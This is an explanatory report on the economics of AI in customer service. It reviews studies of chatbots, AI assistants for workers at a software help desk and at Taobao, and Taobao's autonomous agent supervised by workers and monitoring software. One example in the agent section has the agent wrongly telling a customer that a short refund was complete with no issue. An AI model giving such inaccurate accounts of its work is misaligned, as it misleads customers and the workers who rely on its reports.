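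The bank's estimated cost of serving an active user rose by 18%, mostly because of the online transactions themselves. Each cost 9% as much as a branch transaction, but an active user made about ten a month. Roughly 90% of the bank's online transactions were customers looking at their accounts. The cost estimate assumes that the bank eventually adjusts staff and equipment to match demand, which it may not do. Online users were also more likely to stay with the bank over the next three years, which may have offset the extra cost. The bank did not assign customers to online banking at random, and people who take up a new service may be about to become more active anyway, although Campbell and Frei found no difference in trends before enrolment.

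Neither study tested AI. Unlike a web page, a chatbot can answer a follow-up question about a confusing bill, so it might prevent some of the calls that the insurer's website caused. It could also encourage people to ask about things they would never have phoned about. The closest evidence on AI concerns extra demand caused by failed service, not by easier service. Wang and colleagues review research in which voice-based AI reduced complaints in some cases but increased demand for human workers when it failed to recognise speech.

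If a chatbot raised the number of remaining calls in the example by 14%, from 150 to 171 an hour, the company would need 27 workers instead of 24. Calls would have to rise by about 60% to cancel the whole saving. Extra demand of the size that Kumar and Telang found would therefore reduce the saving but not eliminate it.

A company could badly overstate its savings if it counted every problem the chatbot solves as a call avoided. Suppose the chatbot solves 200 problems an hour while calls to workers fall from 300 to 180. Only 120 calls have disappeared, and the other 80 conversations come from people who would not have phoned. Those customers may be glad of the help, and some may buy more, but the company cannot count their conversations as work saved.

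### How often "always available" software is down

Suppliers describe availability as uptime, the percentage of time that a service is working. Small differences in uptime add up over the 8,760 hours in a year.

| Uptime | Time lost in a year |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 87.6 hours |
| 99.5% | 43.8 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes |

A desk that opens eight hours a day, five days a week, is closed for about 6,680 hours a year, so a chatbot with even 99% uptime greatly extends the hours at which customers can get an answer. Uptime only measures whether the software is running, though, so a chatbot with perfect uptime can still give wrong answers.

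A support chatbot usually depends on several services, such as a language model, a chat platform and the company's own order database. If it needs all three, each works 99.5% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, the chatbot works 98.5% of the time and is down for about 131 hours a year. Downtime would be lower if the services tended to fail at the same time. A buyer should therefore ask for the uptime record of the complete service, including how long the worst outage lasted and whether it came at a busy time.

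Outages are more disruptive for a company that has reduced its staff. If the chatbot in the example fails for an hour on an ordinary day, all 300 calls go to 24 workers, who can answer about 240. The other 60 callers join a queue. The team has few spare workers, so it needs about 70 minutes to clear the queue after the chatbot returns. With the original 36 workers, the company could have handled the same outage and still met its target. To keep that protection, it would have to pay 12 people to be on call, which would use up part of the saving.

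## An AI assistant at a software company's help desk

With an AI assistant, a worker still handles every conversation, so the tool saves labour only if workers can solve more problems per hour. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) estimated that one such tool raised problems solved per hour by 15% on average. The gains were largest for the newest and weakest workers and almost nothing for the best. The tool dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

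### The help desk and the tool

The company sells business software to small and medium-sized firms in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not name it, but a prompt in their appendix includes the phrase "the Intuit customer support team". Customers write in about payroll, taxes, bank transfers or logging in. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what is wrong. The company employs some of the support workers directly and hires the rest through outsourcing firms. In all, 89% work outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines.

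A supplier of AI software built the tool on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. It trained the model further on past customer conversations, labelled with outcomes such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. It gave more weight to chats by top performers. The supplier then adjusted the model to favour empathetic replies and useful technical documents.

During a chat, the tool suggested replies and linked to the company's internal documentation. Only the worker saw this output. The tool made no suggestions on topics for which it had too little training data. On a normal day, 30% to 40% of chats got no suggestion.

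### How the rollout allows a comparison

After a small pilot in August 2020, the company introduced the tool mostly over the following autumn and winter. Each worker had to attend a three-hour online session before using it. Only two people ran these sessions, and the budget capped the number of users. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid leaving customers waiting. As a result, people doing the same job in the same office got the tool at different times. In the average team, the share of workers with the tool rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021.

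The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 workers between September 2019 and June 2021. Of these workers, 1,636 used the tool. They had solved about 2.0 problems an hour before they got it and solved 2.5 afterwards, but they had also gained experience in the meantime. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separate the two with a difference-in-differences regression:

yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + β × AIᵢₜ + γ × Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

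- yᵢₜ is the number of problems that worker i solved per hour in month t.
- δₜ captures whatever affected everyone in that month, such as the tax season.
- αᵢ is the worker's own usual level, which allows for some people always being faster.
- AIᵢₜ is 1 if the worker had the tool that month and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of having it.
- Xᵢₜ is the worker's time in the job, and γ is the effect of that experience.
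- εᵢₜ is everything the other terms leave unexplained.

Without the terms for individual workers and experience, β, the tool's estimated effect, is 0.47 extra problems solved an hour. It falls to 0.37 after accounting for each worker's usual level, and to 0.30 after also accounting for experience. An extra 0.30 is 15% of the 1.97 problems an hour that users solved before they had the tool. The 95% interval is about 12% to 19%, or about 10% to 20% after allowing for the possibility that workers at the same location have good and bad months together.

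β measures the tool's effect only under the usual difference-in-differences assumption of equal change, for which the chat records give some support. Before workers got the tool, the length of their chats differed from the expected pattern by less than a minute, mostly within the range of chance. But managers chose who went first, and they may have picked people who were about to improve.

To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced the date each worker got the tool with the date the first member of that worker's team got it. The estimate rose to 0.55, whereas favouritism by managers would have lowered it. However, this version also shows a seven-point rise in the share of problems solved, far more than the main analysis does, so it is better evidence that the tool helped than of how much it helped.

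The regression estimate is also reliable only if workers did not change their behaviour in anticipation of the tool and the tool did not affect colleagues who lacked it. If those colleagues picked up good phrases from workers who had the tool, for example, the regression would understate the benefit.

The simple regression can also mislead if the effect varies over time or between early and late users, because it partly compares new users with people who already have the tool. Four methods designed for this problem gave estimates from 0.22 to 0.58, or about 11% to 29%. All four show a clear gain, but its size depends heavily on the method, even though Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the results similar.

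In the pilot, the company randomly gave the tool to about half of some 50 workers, but the researchers could not identify the control group. They instead compared the 22 pilot users with other workers who did not yet have the tool and found a gain of about 10%. This comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the original design would have provided.

### What makes up the 15%

Problems solved per hour equal chats per hour multiplied by the share of chats in which the problem was solved. Before the company introduced the tool, that was 2.4 × 82%, or 1.97. The table shows how each factor changed, with intervals calculated from the standard errors.

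| Measure | Before the tool | Change | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 | +0.24 to +0.37 |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 | +0.30 to +0.43 |
| Length of a chat, in minutes | 43 | −3.7 | −4.5 to −3.0 |
| Share of problems solved | 82% | +1.3 points | −0.4 to +3.0 points |
| Net promoter score | 80 | −0.1 | −1.1 to +0.9 |

Almost all of the gain came from workers handling more chats. Shorter chats alone would raise chats per hour by 9% to 10%, and having slightly more chats open at once, about 1.8 instead of 1.7, added another 5%. The share of chats solved and customers' ratings barely changed, so on average the extra speed did not reduce quality.

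Brynjolfsson and colleagues use "handle time" to mean the duration of a chat. The working time spent on each chat is closer to 60 minutes divided by chats per hour. Assuming workers were busy throughout, this fell from 25 minutes to about 22, or 13%.

The company used its own algorithm to determine whether a problem was solved, based on the text of the chat and the customer's later contacts. Some outsourcing firms did not record these results consistently, so the 15% figure is based on about 2,160 workers, not all 5,172.

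Many articles give the gain as 14%, a figure from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 draft. The estimated effect was the same 0.30 problems an hour, but in the draft they divided it by 2.17, the average for the whole sample, including months when workers already had the tool. In the later version they divided it by 1.97, the average for users before they got the tool, which is the more natural starting point. The draft also counted 5,179 workers and about 1,100 more chats, a difference too small to matter. Both percentages are still quoted, partly because the 2023 abstract is still on the website of the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the draft.

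### Who gained and who did not

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured skill by ranking workers against others at the same employer on speed, share of problems solved and customer ratings. They then divided the workers into fifths by their results over the three months before the tool arrived.

| Group when the tool arrived | Extra problems solved per hour | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least skilled fifth | 0.53 | 0.43 to 0.62 |
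| Second fifth | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.42 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.39 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.37 |
| Most skilled fifth | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.14 |
| Less than 1 month in the job | 0.71 | 0.58 to 0.84 |
| 1–2 months | 0.39 | 0.31 to 0.47 |
| 3–6 months | 0.36 | 0.23 to 0.49 |
| 7–12 months | 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.44 |
| More than 12 months | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.14 |

The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. Among the most skilled, the share of problems solved and customer ratings both fell slightly, by more than chance would explain. The same happened among workers with over a year in the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the AI's suggestions may have distracted these workers or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. Skilled workers, like their colleagues, still followed more suggestions as the months went by.

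Luck may explain part of the gap in gains between weak and strong workers. Some people rank in the bottom fifth because of an unlucky three months and would have recovered without the assistant, while some at the top would have slipped back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that output rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds alike. Luck therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could still have widened the gap.

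The results by experience are less exposed to this problem, because time in the job does not depend on a lucky quarter. But newcomers improve quickly without any tool, and the equation for this comparison does not adjust for that, although a note under the corresponding chart lists such an adjustment. If the adjustment was missing, the 0.71 for the newest workers is too high.

Newcomers also improved faster with the tool. All started out solving about 1.8 problems an hour. Those who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 in two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

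### Whether strong workers' habits spread

The supplier gave extra weight to top performers' chats, so the tool may have passed their methods on to everyone else. Raymond told Wong and Ma (2023) of the American broadcaster NPR that the best workers already did what the tool recommended, so newer workers had the most to gain.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software to score how similar the most and least skilled fifths of workers were in what they wrote to customers. A score of 1 means two texts have the same content, and two differently worded questions about trouble logging in score 0.68. The similarity between the two groups' chats was 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it, and the weaker workers' writing changed more. They call this "only suggestive", since customers may also have asked about different things. Workers who paste the tool's replies will also write more alike no matter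 whose chats it was trained on.

The tool shortened chats by 10% on the topics a worker saw most often and by 14% on those the worker saw least, so it was apparently most useful where the worker lacked knowledge. That knowledge could have come from the linked documents rather than from colleagues' chats. A direct test would need a version of the tool trained without the top performers' chats, which the study did not include. The spread of good habits is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation of the results.

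Workers followed 38% of suggestions on average. The fifth who followed the fewest in their first month resolved 0.21 more problems an hour with the assistant, and the fifth who followed the most resolved 0.43 more. These groups may have differed in other ways, though. A reply also counted as following a suggestion if the worker typed something very similar unprompted.

To test whether workers had learned from the tool, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at chats during its major outages. Even without the tool, these chats were 15% to 25% shorter than chats before it was introduced. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed many of its suggestions but not among those who had followed few. It appeared only after workers had used the tool for some time, as one would expect if they were learning.

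This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Chats shortened by only 10% to 15% outside outages, less than during them, and the tool is unlikely to have helped more when it was off. Outages were rare and may have coincided with easier chats, and some workers kept receiving suggestions during them. In the same analysis, chats had already been getting about two minutes shorter before the tool arrived. The estimated reduction after the longest use of the tool is two minutes, which could be due to chance. Some learning is likely, but these figures are not enough to determine how much.

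The English in workers' messages to customers also improved, according to scores from Google's Gemini model. Clarity and resemblance to a native speaker's writing each rose by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, on which most workers had started between 4.3 and 4.7. The gain was larger in the Philippines than in the United States. The workers' own English may not have improved, because the scored messages included text copied from the tool.

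### Whether the best workers are paid for their contribution

If the tool depends on top performers' chats, those workers have helped raise their colleagues' output while gaining little themselves. In HR Brew's *Preparing for generative AI’s impact on productivity may include rethinking performance management* (2023), Brynjolfsson argued that good managers would value these employees more because their skill now improves other people's calls. The article also raised the question of whether this was good for the employees.

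Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote in their 2023 draft that top workers generally received no pay for supplying training data. These workers might even lose money, they wrote, because bonuses depended on performance relative to colleagues, who were catching up. Their later version instead describes the bonuses as rewards for hitting targets such as chats per hour. Managers estimated that the bonuses made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay.

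Under that system, many workers could have earned more at first. But managers warned that companies commonly raise the targets once too many people meet them. The researchers had no pay records, so they could not check whether anyone's pay rose or fell.

The company also has a practical reason to reward its best workers. If they accept more suggestions and write fewer original replies, future versions of the tool will have less to learn from. The study found no sign of this, as people who started with later versions gained about as much in their first month as earlier users had.

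### Friendlier customers and staff turnover

Help-desk workers often face swearing and abuse. A language model rated the tone of customers' messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). With the AI assistant, the average rose by 0.18 from about 0.14, a large change equal to half a standard deviation. Customers were more pleasant during the chat, but in the satisfaction survey afterwards they were no more likely to recommend the worker.

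Customers also asked for a manager less often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that these requests fell by almost 25%, from a baseline of about 6% of chats, but their average estimate is a fall of 0.9 percentage points, or about 15% of that baseline. The decline was gradual, so the larger figure may describe the later months.

Keeping workers longer could save a lot of money. The study cites industry estimates that 60% of call-centre workers leave each year and that each departure costs an American employer $10,000 to $20,000. Among workers with less than six months' experience, those with the tool were about 10 percentage points less likely to leave in a given month, against a baseline of 25%. The tool had no clear effect on departures among workers with more than a year in the job.

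Brynjolfsson and colleagues advise more caution about this result than about their other results. A person leaves only once, so the regression cannot adjust for each worker's usual behaviour, and managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay.

The comparison group probably exaggerates the effect as well, because the researchers left out the months that eventual users worked before getting the tool. Suppose ten newcomers start without it, two leave in the first month, and four of the others get it in the second. Leaving out those four raises the first month's departure rate from two in ten to two in six.

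The baseline turnover rate looks too high. An annual rate of 60% is roughly 7% a month, but the average in the study's turnover data is 29% a month. Across 17,902 monthly records, that implies about 5,150 departures, nearly one for every worker in the study. The data may count a worker's last recorded month as a departure even if the records ended there for another reason. The tool may well have made the job more bearable, but the size of its effect on turnover is too uncertain to include in a business case.

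### One company and an early model

GPT-3 is many generations behind the models companies can buy now. Newer software might help experienced workers too, because it can handle harder problems, or it might add little if workers already get good answers from other tools. The help desk's chats also took most of an hour and its product was fairly stable, so the software had time to be useful and plenty of relevant examples. In a later experiment at Taobao, where chats take minutes, Ni and colleagues found smaller time savings.

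The tool never answered customers on its own. Workers could discard a wrong suggestion before it did any harm, and they left more than half of the suggestions unused.

For a buyer, the largest gap in the study is cost. It reports neither the price of the software nor the value of the hours spent on training, though the company limited the number of users because it considered the tool expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could have handled the same problems with 12% fewer working hours, but they did not observe whether the company cut staff, hired fewer people or answered more questions.

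## An AI assistant at Taobao: faster chats, same rate of repeat contact

The software firm's assistant increased the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, but chats there took most of an hour. In early 2024, Alibaba ran a randomised test of an assistant on Taobao, where the average chat takes less than eight minutes and about three-quarters of chats concern refunds. The assistant made chats slightly shorter and customers' ratings slightly higher, but customers came back with the same problem just as often.

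### How the experiment worked

Ni and colleagues studied 5,940 workers who had been in the job for less than a year, with an average of about four months. They made up 15.6% of Taobao's own customer-service workers. Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of them the assistant from 23 January to 19 February 2024, while the other 3,045 worked without it. The data also cover the previous four weeks, when nobody had the assistant. Over the eight weeks, these workers handled about 2.56 million chats, and customers rated about 389,000 of them.

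Customers first talked to Taobao's chatbot and reached a worker if they asked for one. The AI assistant then showed the worker a suggested diagnosis (for example, that the customer wanted to know the status of an exchange) and a suggested solution (for example, speeding up the exchange).

Workers used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats, sending it unchanged in 17.1% and editing it in 4.4%. About 18% of the workers with access never used the tool, and 6% used it in every chat. Use rose during the four weeks, mostly because workers sent more suggestions unchanged.

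### The effect of access and the effect of use

The table shows both the effect of giving a worker the tool and the estimated effect of using it. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Measure | Average | Effect of access | 95% interval for access | Effect of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to identify the issue | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −10.0% to −5.7% | −27.6% |
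| Chat duration | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −2.1% to −0.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.042 | +0.007 to +0.077 | +0.184 |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −2.2 to −0.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 38% | 0.0 points | −0.4 to +0.4 points | 0.0 points |

Access to the assistant saved about five seconds per chat, roughly three of them while the worker was identifying the issue. Workers with access handled about 19 chats a day, so each saved about a minute and a half of chat time daily. Because they usually had two or three chats open at once, the saving in working time was closer to half a minute a day. They do not appear to have handled more chats than colleagues without access, and in the lowest-rated fifth of workers, those with access handled slightly fewer.

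The effect of using the tool is the effect of having access to it divided by the resulting increase in use. Access led workers to use a suggestion in about one more chat in four, so the effect of use is about four times the effect of access. For ratings, it is 0.042 ÷ 0.228 = 0.184, where 0.228 is the increase in use on days when a worker received a rating. For times, Ni and colleagues divide the change in the logarithm of the time. The logarithm of the time to identify the issue changed by −0.082, and −0.082 ÷ 0.254 = −0.323. Since e^(−0.323) = 0.724, using the tool cut that time by 27.6%. The increase of 0.254 is larger than the 21.5% of chats above because it gives each worker's day equal weight, and workers with more chats open used the tool less.

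To check whether the tool affected workers who ignored it, Ni and colleagues compared workers who had access but never used it with workers who had no access. Both groups took practically the same time to identify the issue, as expected if the tool helps only those who use it. Ratings, however, rose by 0.039 points for workers who never used the tool, almost as much as the 0.042 for everyone with access. This could be chance, but the check is too imprecise to show that the improvement in ratings came from using suggestions. The 0.184 estimate for ratings is therefore less certain than the 27.6% estimate for time.

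### Better ratings without more lasting solutions

Customers made contact again about the same issue within three days after 38% of chats, and the assistant had no detectable effect on this rate. The interval for the effect of access to the assistant excludes changes of more than about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. The interval for the effect of using it is wider, at about 1.8 points either way.

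Ni and colleagues attribute this to Alibaba's rules on what workers may offer, which did not change during the experiment. The tool could help a worker recognise a refund problem sooner, but it could not approve a refund that the rules forbade. Customers may rate a chat more highly when the refusal is quick and clear than when it is slow and confused, but still come back the next day in either case.

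Customers also had to do less in the chats. When workers used the tool, customers wrote shorter messages, uploaded fewer pictures and sent more brief replies such as "yes" or "okay". Workers replied 5.5% faster, although they spent as long typing as before. These changes could plausibly raise ratings even if workers solved no more problems. The tool did not affect how often customers rated a chat, which makes it less likely that the improvement in ratings came from a change in which customers gave them.

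A small drop in repeat contact can save as much staff time as faster chats. Suppose every chat, including a follow-up, has a 38% chance of leading to another. A problem then takes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 1.61 chats on average. Reducing that chance by 0.7 percentage points would save as much chat time as the assistant's 1.1% cut in duration. The experiment was large enough to detect such a reduction and found none, which a company that looked only at speed and ratings would have missed.

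### Worse results for the highest-rated workers

Ni and colleagues divided the workers into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the experiment. The table shows the effect of access on each group.

| Earlier customer ratings | Chats using a suggestion | Time to identify the issue | Chat duration | Rating | Repeat contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | −6.4% | −5.7% | +0.81 | 0.0 points |
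| Second fifth | 25.3% | −10.4% | −1.6% | +0.19 | −0.1 points |
| Middle fifth | 21.9% | −10.9% | −2.3% | +0.08 | −0.2 points |
| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | −7.1% | +0.3% | −0.02 | −0.3 points |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | −3.9% | +1.3% | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

Every group identified issues faster, but only the lowest and middle fifths had clearly shorter chats. In the highest fifth, ratings fell and repeat contact rose, both by more than chance would readily explain. Repeat contact didn't detectably change in any other group.

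Luck probably exaggerates the differences in ratings, as it may have exaggerated the gains at the software firm. Each worker had only about 37 rated chats in the four weeks used for the ranking, so a few very high or very low ratings could move someone into a different fifth.

Comparing workers in the same fifth with and without the tool would remove this problem, but the published regression lists no adjustment for how each fifth would have changed without the tool. Among workers who got the tool, the lowest fifth's average rating rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, which is almost exactly the 0.81 that Ni and colleagues attribute to the tool. They report that their results also hold when they rank workers by other measures, such as speed, which should reduce the problem for ratings.

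The estimated effects of using the tool for each fifth are even less reliable, because calculating them involves dividing by a small rate of use, which magnifies any error. By these estimates, using the tool raises a chat's rating by 2.1 points for the lowest fifth and lowers it by 1.5 for the highest. Both changes are implausibly large on a five-point scale for two lines of suggested text.

The rise in repeat contact is better evidence of harm, because the ranking did not use that measure. Using the tool raised repeat contact by 4.1 percentage points in the highest fifth. Customers who returned within ten minutes accounted for 3.5 of those points, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who returns that quickly may have left the chat before the worker had finished helping.

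### What may go wrong when workers juggle chats

Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted the way these workers moved between chats. A worker who sends a suggestion with one click may use the few seconds saved to answer someone else. The first customer then waits until the worker returns to their chat.

To test this, the researchers measured how long workers spent sending messages in other chats before coming back. This took up 181 seconds of an average 466-second chat. Using the tool increased that time by about 27% for the highest fifth of workers, while reducing it for most other groups. The highest fifth also took 9% longer to reply. Their delays came after the opening stage, when the assistant was no longer making suggestions. They took 17% longer to reply while carrying out the solution and 19% longer while confirming that it had worked.

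In chats before the experiment, longer absences were associated with lower ratings and more repeat contact. But workers may have been away longer because a case was difficult, so this does not show that the absences caused the worse outcomes. The 27% increase narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Several other explanations fit the data less well. The highest fifth handled much the same mix of issues as the others, and the suggestions they received matched the final diagnosis about as often, but they used the suggestions less. They did not have more chats open than equally ranked colleagues without the tool, and they took no longer to decide whether to use a suggestion. It remains unclear why only they switched between chats more. About half of their switches were to a chat in its opening stage, as in most other groups.

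The workers in the highest fifth were also new to the job, so the experiment provides little evidence about people with years of experience. Alibaba launched the assistant for all workers on 20 February, the day after the experiment ended, when the three-day window for repeat contact was still open for customers from the last chats.

Five months later, 834 workers answered an anonymous survey about the tool. Of the highest-ranked performers, 61% agreed that it improved their service quality, although the experiment had found lower ratings and more repeat contact among its top fifth of workers. Two-thirds of all respondents said they tended to follow suggestions at busy times, but workers in the experiment had used them slightly less when they had more chats open. These differences may arise because the survey included people whose experience fell outside the experiment's range, or because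 habits had changed, but managers should still check such answers against the chat records.

### Why the saving was smaller than at the software firm

The software firm's 15% gain is in problems solved per hour, so it is not directly comparable with Taobao's 1.1%. The software firm's chats became about 9% shorter, so the gap in chat duration is smaller but still large.

The assistant at Taobao could save much less time. Workers needed only 36 seconds to identify an issue, so even instant diagnosis would have shortened the average chat by less than 8%. Workers spent much of the rest waiting for customers, whose delays in replying totaled 261 seconds per chat. The tool had no clear effect on those delays. Workers sometimes also had to contact a seller or get approval for a solution, which a suggested message could not speed up.

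Low use explains only part of the gap, because even in chats where workers used a suggestion, the estimated saving was 4.1%, or about 19 seconds. The software firm's assistant offered help throughout long technical conversations, while Taobao's mainly helped with the opening. Taobao's test also lasted only four weeks, and use was still rising when it ended. Removing the worker from short, standard chats could save far more time than helping the worker, and Alibaba tried this next with the autonomous agent studied by Wang and colleagues.

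### Faster replies at a meal-delivery company

Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, tested an older assistant at an American company that delivers prepared meals. The experiment involved 138 workers, and the data cover 256,934 conversations between December 2020 and November 2021. The company randomised the date each worker got the tool, so those still waiting served as the comparison group. It told workers only the day before, so they had little time to change their behaviour in anticipation.

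Workers with the tool replied 22% faster, and customers' messages at the end of a chat were more positive by 0.45 points on a scale with a maximum of 2. Two other analyses of the data gave increases of about 16% and 33% in reply speed, and of 0.28 and 0.42 points in tone.

Workers with the tool replied faster but also sent more messages, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. The 22% cut in reply time therefore does not necessarily mean less work, and it is not comparable with Taobao's 1.1% cut in chat duration. The article also reports a 70% cut in reply time for a brand-new worker, but this is a projection for a hypothetical person with no experience. When Zhang and Narayandas split the workers at the median of 190 days in the job, the reductions were about 36% for the newer half and 28% for the others.

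As at Taobao, the tool could improve a conversation without fixing the cause of the complaint. One customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries after the company opened a new fulfilment centre. The assistant helped the worker find the cause, and the worker offered credit, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution". Tone improved by an estimated 0.26 points for repeat complaints, with a wide margin of error, and by 0.41 points for requests to cancel a subscription, where the worker could offer a different meal plan.

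The assistant also affected workers' mood, according to a companion paper, *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2025). Workers who only handled chats reported being happier once they had the tool, but those who also answered phone calls or emails became less happy on average, because their mood fell on days when they worked without it. The company had not randomly assigned workers to channels, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed to these results.

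Quick replies could backfire when a customer reached a worker after a chatbot had failed to understand them. Customers who got a very quick reply suspected they were still talking to the chatbot, and a longer delay improved the tone of their messages.

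## Autonomous agents that answer customers: Taobao and Nubank

Taobao's AI assistant saved only about five seconds per chat, because a worker still handled every one. In August 2024, Alibaba tested an autonomous agent on Taobao that could finish chats by itself. The agent shortened the chats it took, but customers rated them lower, and it could finish only about 2% of Taobao's chats without a worker. Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, has since reported large gains from newer agents, although it compared them with its older support software.

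### How Alibaba divided the work

Alibaba built the agent in May 2024 around a large language model. The agent looks at the customer's order and earlier chats to identify the problem, asks follow-up questions, and applies the same written procedures workers use. These are decision trees that set out what to reply and do in common situations.

The agent took only "eligible" chats, which concerned standardised issues it could in principle resolve alone. Judging from Wang and colleagues' figures, about 55% of its chats were about payments, compared with 7% of all chats in the experiment. After-sales problems, the largest category overall at 47%, made up about 12% of the agent's chats.

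A worker supervised each of these chats while also serving other customers. Workers could not watch everything, so two algorithms monitored the chats too. One checked the customer's messages for signs of frustration, and the other checked whether the customer had started asking about something outside the agent's scope. If either detected a problem, the worker took over and finished the chat. Workers could also step in earlier on their own judgement.

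One chat in the study shows why Alibaba wanted a worker there. A customer had paid 653 for a product and was refunded only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The worker who took over found that the missing money was a service fee and refunded it.

Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent and 345 to work without it. The test ran for 17 days. The data also cover the two weeks before it, when nobody had the agent, and include 680,676 chats in total.

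### Shorter chats, lower ratings

The table shows the effects of giving workers the agent, with 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Chats | Share of chats | Duration | Rating, from 1 to 5 | Repeat contact within seven days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | −3.2% | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.12) | +0.3 points (−0.5 to +1.1) |
| Eligible | 5.8% | −16.8% | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) | +2.3 points (−0.6 to +5.2) |
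| Ineligible | 94.2% | −1.8% | +0.09 (+0.03 to +0.16) | +0.2 points (−0.6 to +1.0) |

Customers in eligible chats gave ratings 0.412 points lower than they would have without the agent. That is a large drop on a five-point scale, about ten times the size of the gain from Taobao's AI assistant.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had little effect on repeat contact. The data support this for all chats together, where the interval rules out a rise of more than about one percentage point, but for eligible chats the interval allows a rise of up to five points. When the researchers repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, they found a 2.5-point increase for eligible chats that is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent may therefore have solved somewhat fewer problems than workers did.

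An increase of that size would offset only part of the time saved. If eligible chats had the platform's average repeat-contact rate of 43%, raising it by 2.3 points would add about 4% to the number of chats, which would offset about a quarter of the reduction in duration.

The agent may not have saved Alibaba any wages, because Taobao pays its workers per chat and paid them even for eligible chats that the agent finished alone. The study also measured how long eligible chats lasted, but not how much time workers spent on each one, which would include any time spent monitoring the agent.

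More than half of the time saving came from ineligible chats, which the agent did not handle. These chats became only 1.8% shorter, but there were 16 times as many of them as eligible chats. Workers with the agent spent about six seconds less per ineligible chat attending to other customers, and they switched away slightly less often. Wang and colleagues think the agent freed workers' attention for these chats.

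Pay may have contributed too. The study describes a bonus for good service in ineligible chats but only a payment per chat for eligible ones, which gave workers a good reason to concentrate on the ineligible chats and leave the eligible ones to the agent.

### Four ways the agent's chats ended

The agent handled 11,507 chats during the test. Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of these with similar chats that workers without the agent had handled from start to finish, and sorted them by how they ended:

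- In a technical escalation, the monitoring software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities.
- In an emotional escalation, it detected frustration or doubts about the service.
- In a human-initiated escalation, the worker took over before the software raised an alarm.
- The remaining chats had no escalation, so the agent finished them alone.

| Outcome | Share of the agent's chats | Duration, as published | Duration, converted | Rating | Repeat contact |
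| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | −0.01 | +0.4 points |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Human-initiated escalation | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.86 | −0.6 points |

The table has two columns for duration because the published figures are changes in the logarithm of the time, which the paper treats as percentages. This makes little difference for small changes, so the 16.8% reduction for all eligible chats becomes 15.5% when converted. The difference is larger for chats with no escalation, which took about half as long as a worker's chats (e^(−0.646) = 0.524), rather than the third implied by reading −0.646 as a percentage.

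Technical escalations took more time but did not detectably worsen ratings or repeat contact. The customer started with an agent that could not help, and the worker then solved the problem about as well as if there had been no agent. Emotional escalations were worse on every measure. The fall in repeat contact after human-initiated escalations could be due to chance, as could the small change in chats that the agent finished alone.

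### Why matching is weaker than random assignment

These comparisons are less reliable than the results for all eligible chats, because how a chat ended was not randomly assigned. Wang and colleagues paired chats by type of problem, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, the customer's history and the worker's past performance, but chats that begin alike can still turn out very differently.

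Suppose ten customers ask where their money is, and one of them has a problem that would infuriate anybody. If the agent serves all ten, that customer's chat becomes an emotional escalation. The matched chat from the other group will probably be one of the nine ordinary ones. The comparison then attributes the anger to the agent, though a worker might have faced it too. For chats with no escalation, the error favors the agent. The agent finished these alone partly because they turned out to be easy, so the 48% reduction in duration is probably too large.

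Averaging the matched figures for the four outcomes, weighted by their shares, gives a rough check on them. The average fall in ratings is about 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 in the randomised comparison. But chats are only about 9% shorter on average, compared with 15.5% in the randomised comparison, so the matched figures for time are only a rough guide.

### Customers disliked even the chats that went smoothly

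About two-thirds of the fall in ratings came from chats that the agent finished alone. Better monitoring would not have prevented this part, because nothing in those chats set off an alarm. If these chats were easier than the ones they were matched with, customers should have rated them higher, so the agent's true effect on their ratings may be worse than −0.86.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's style of communication, because these customers came back no more often than others. That is plausible, but a customer who gets a quick, formulaic refusal may also leave a rating of 1 and never write again.

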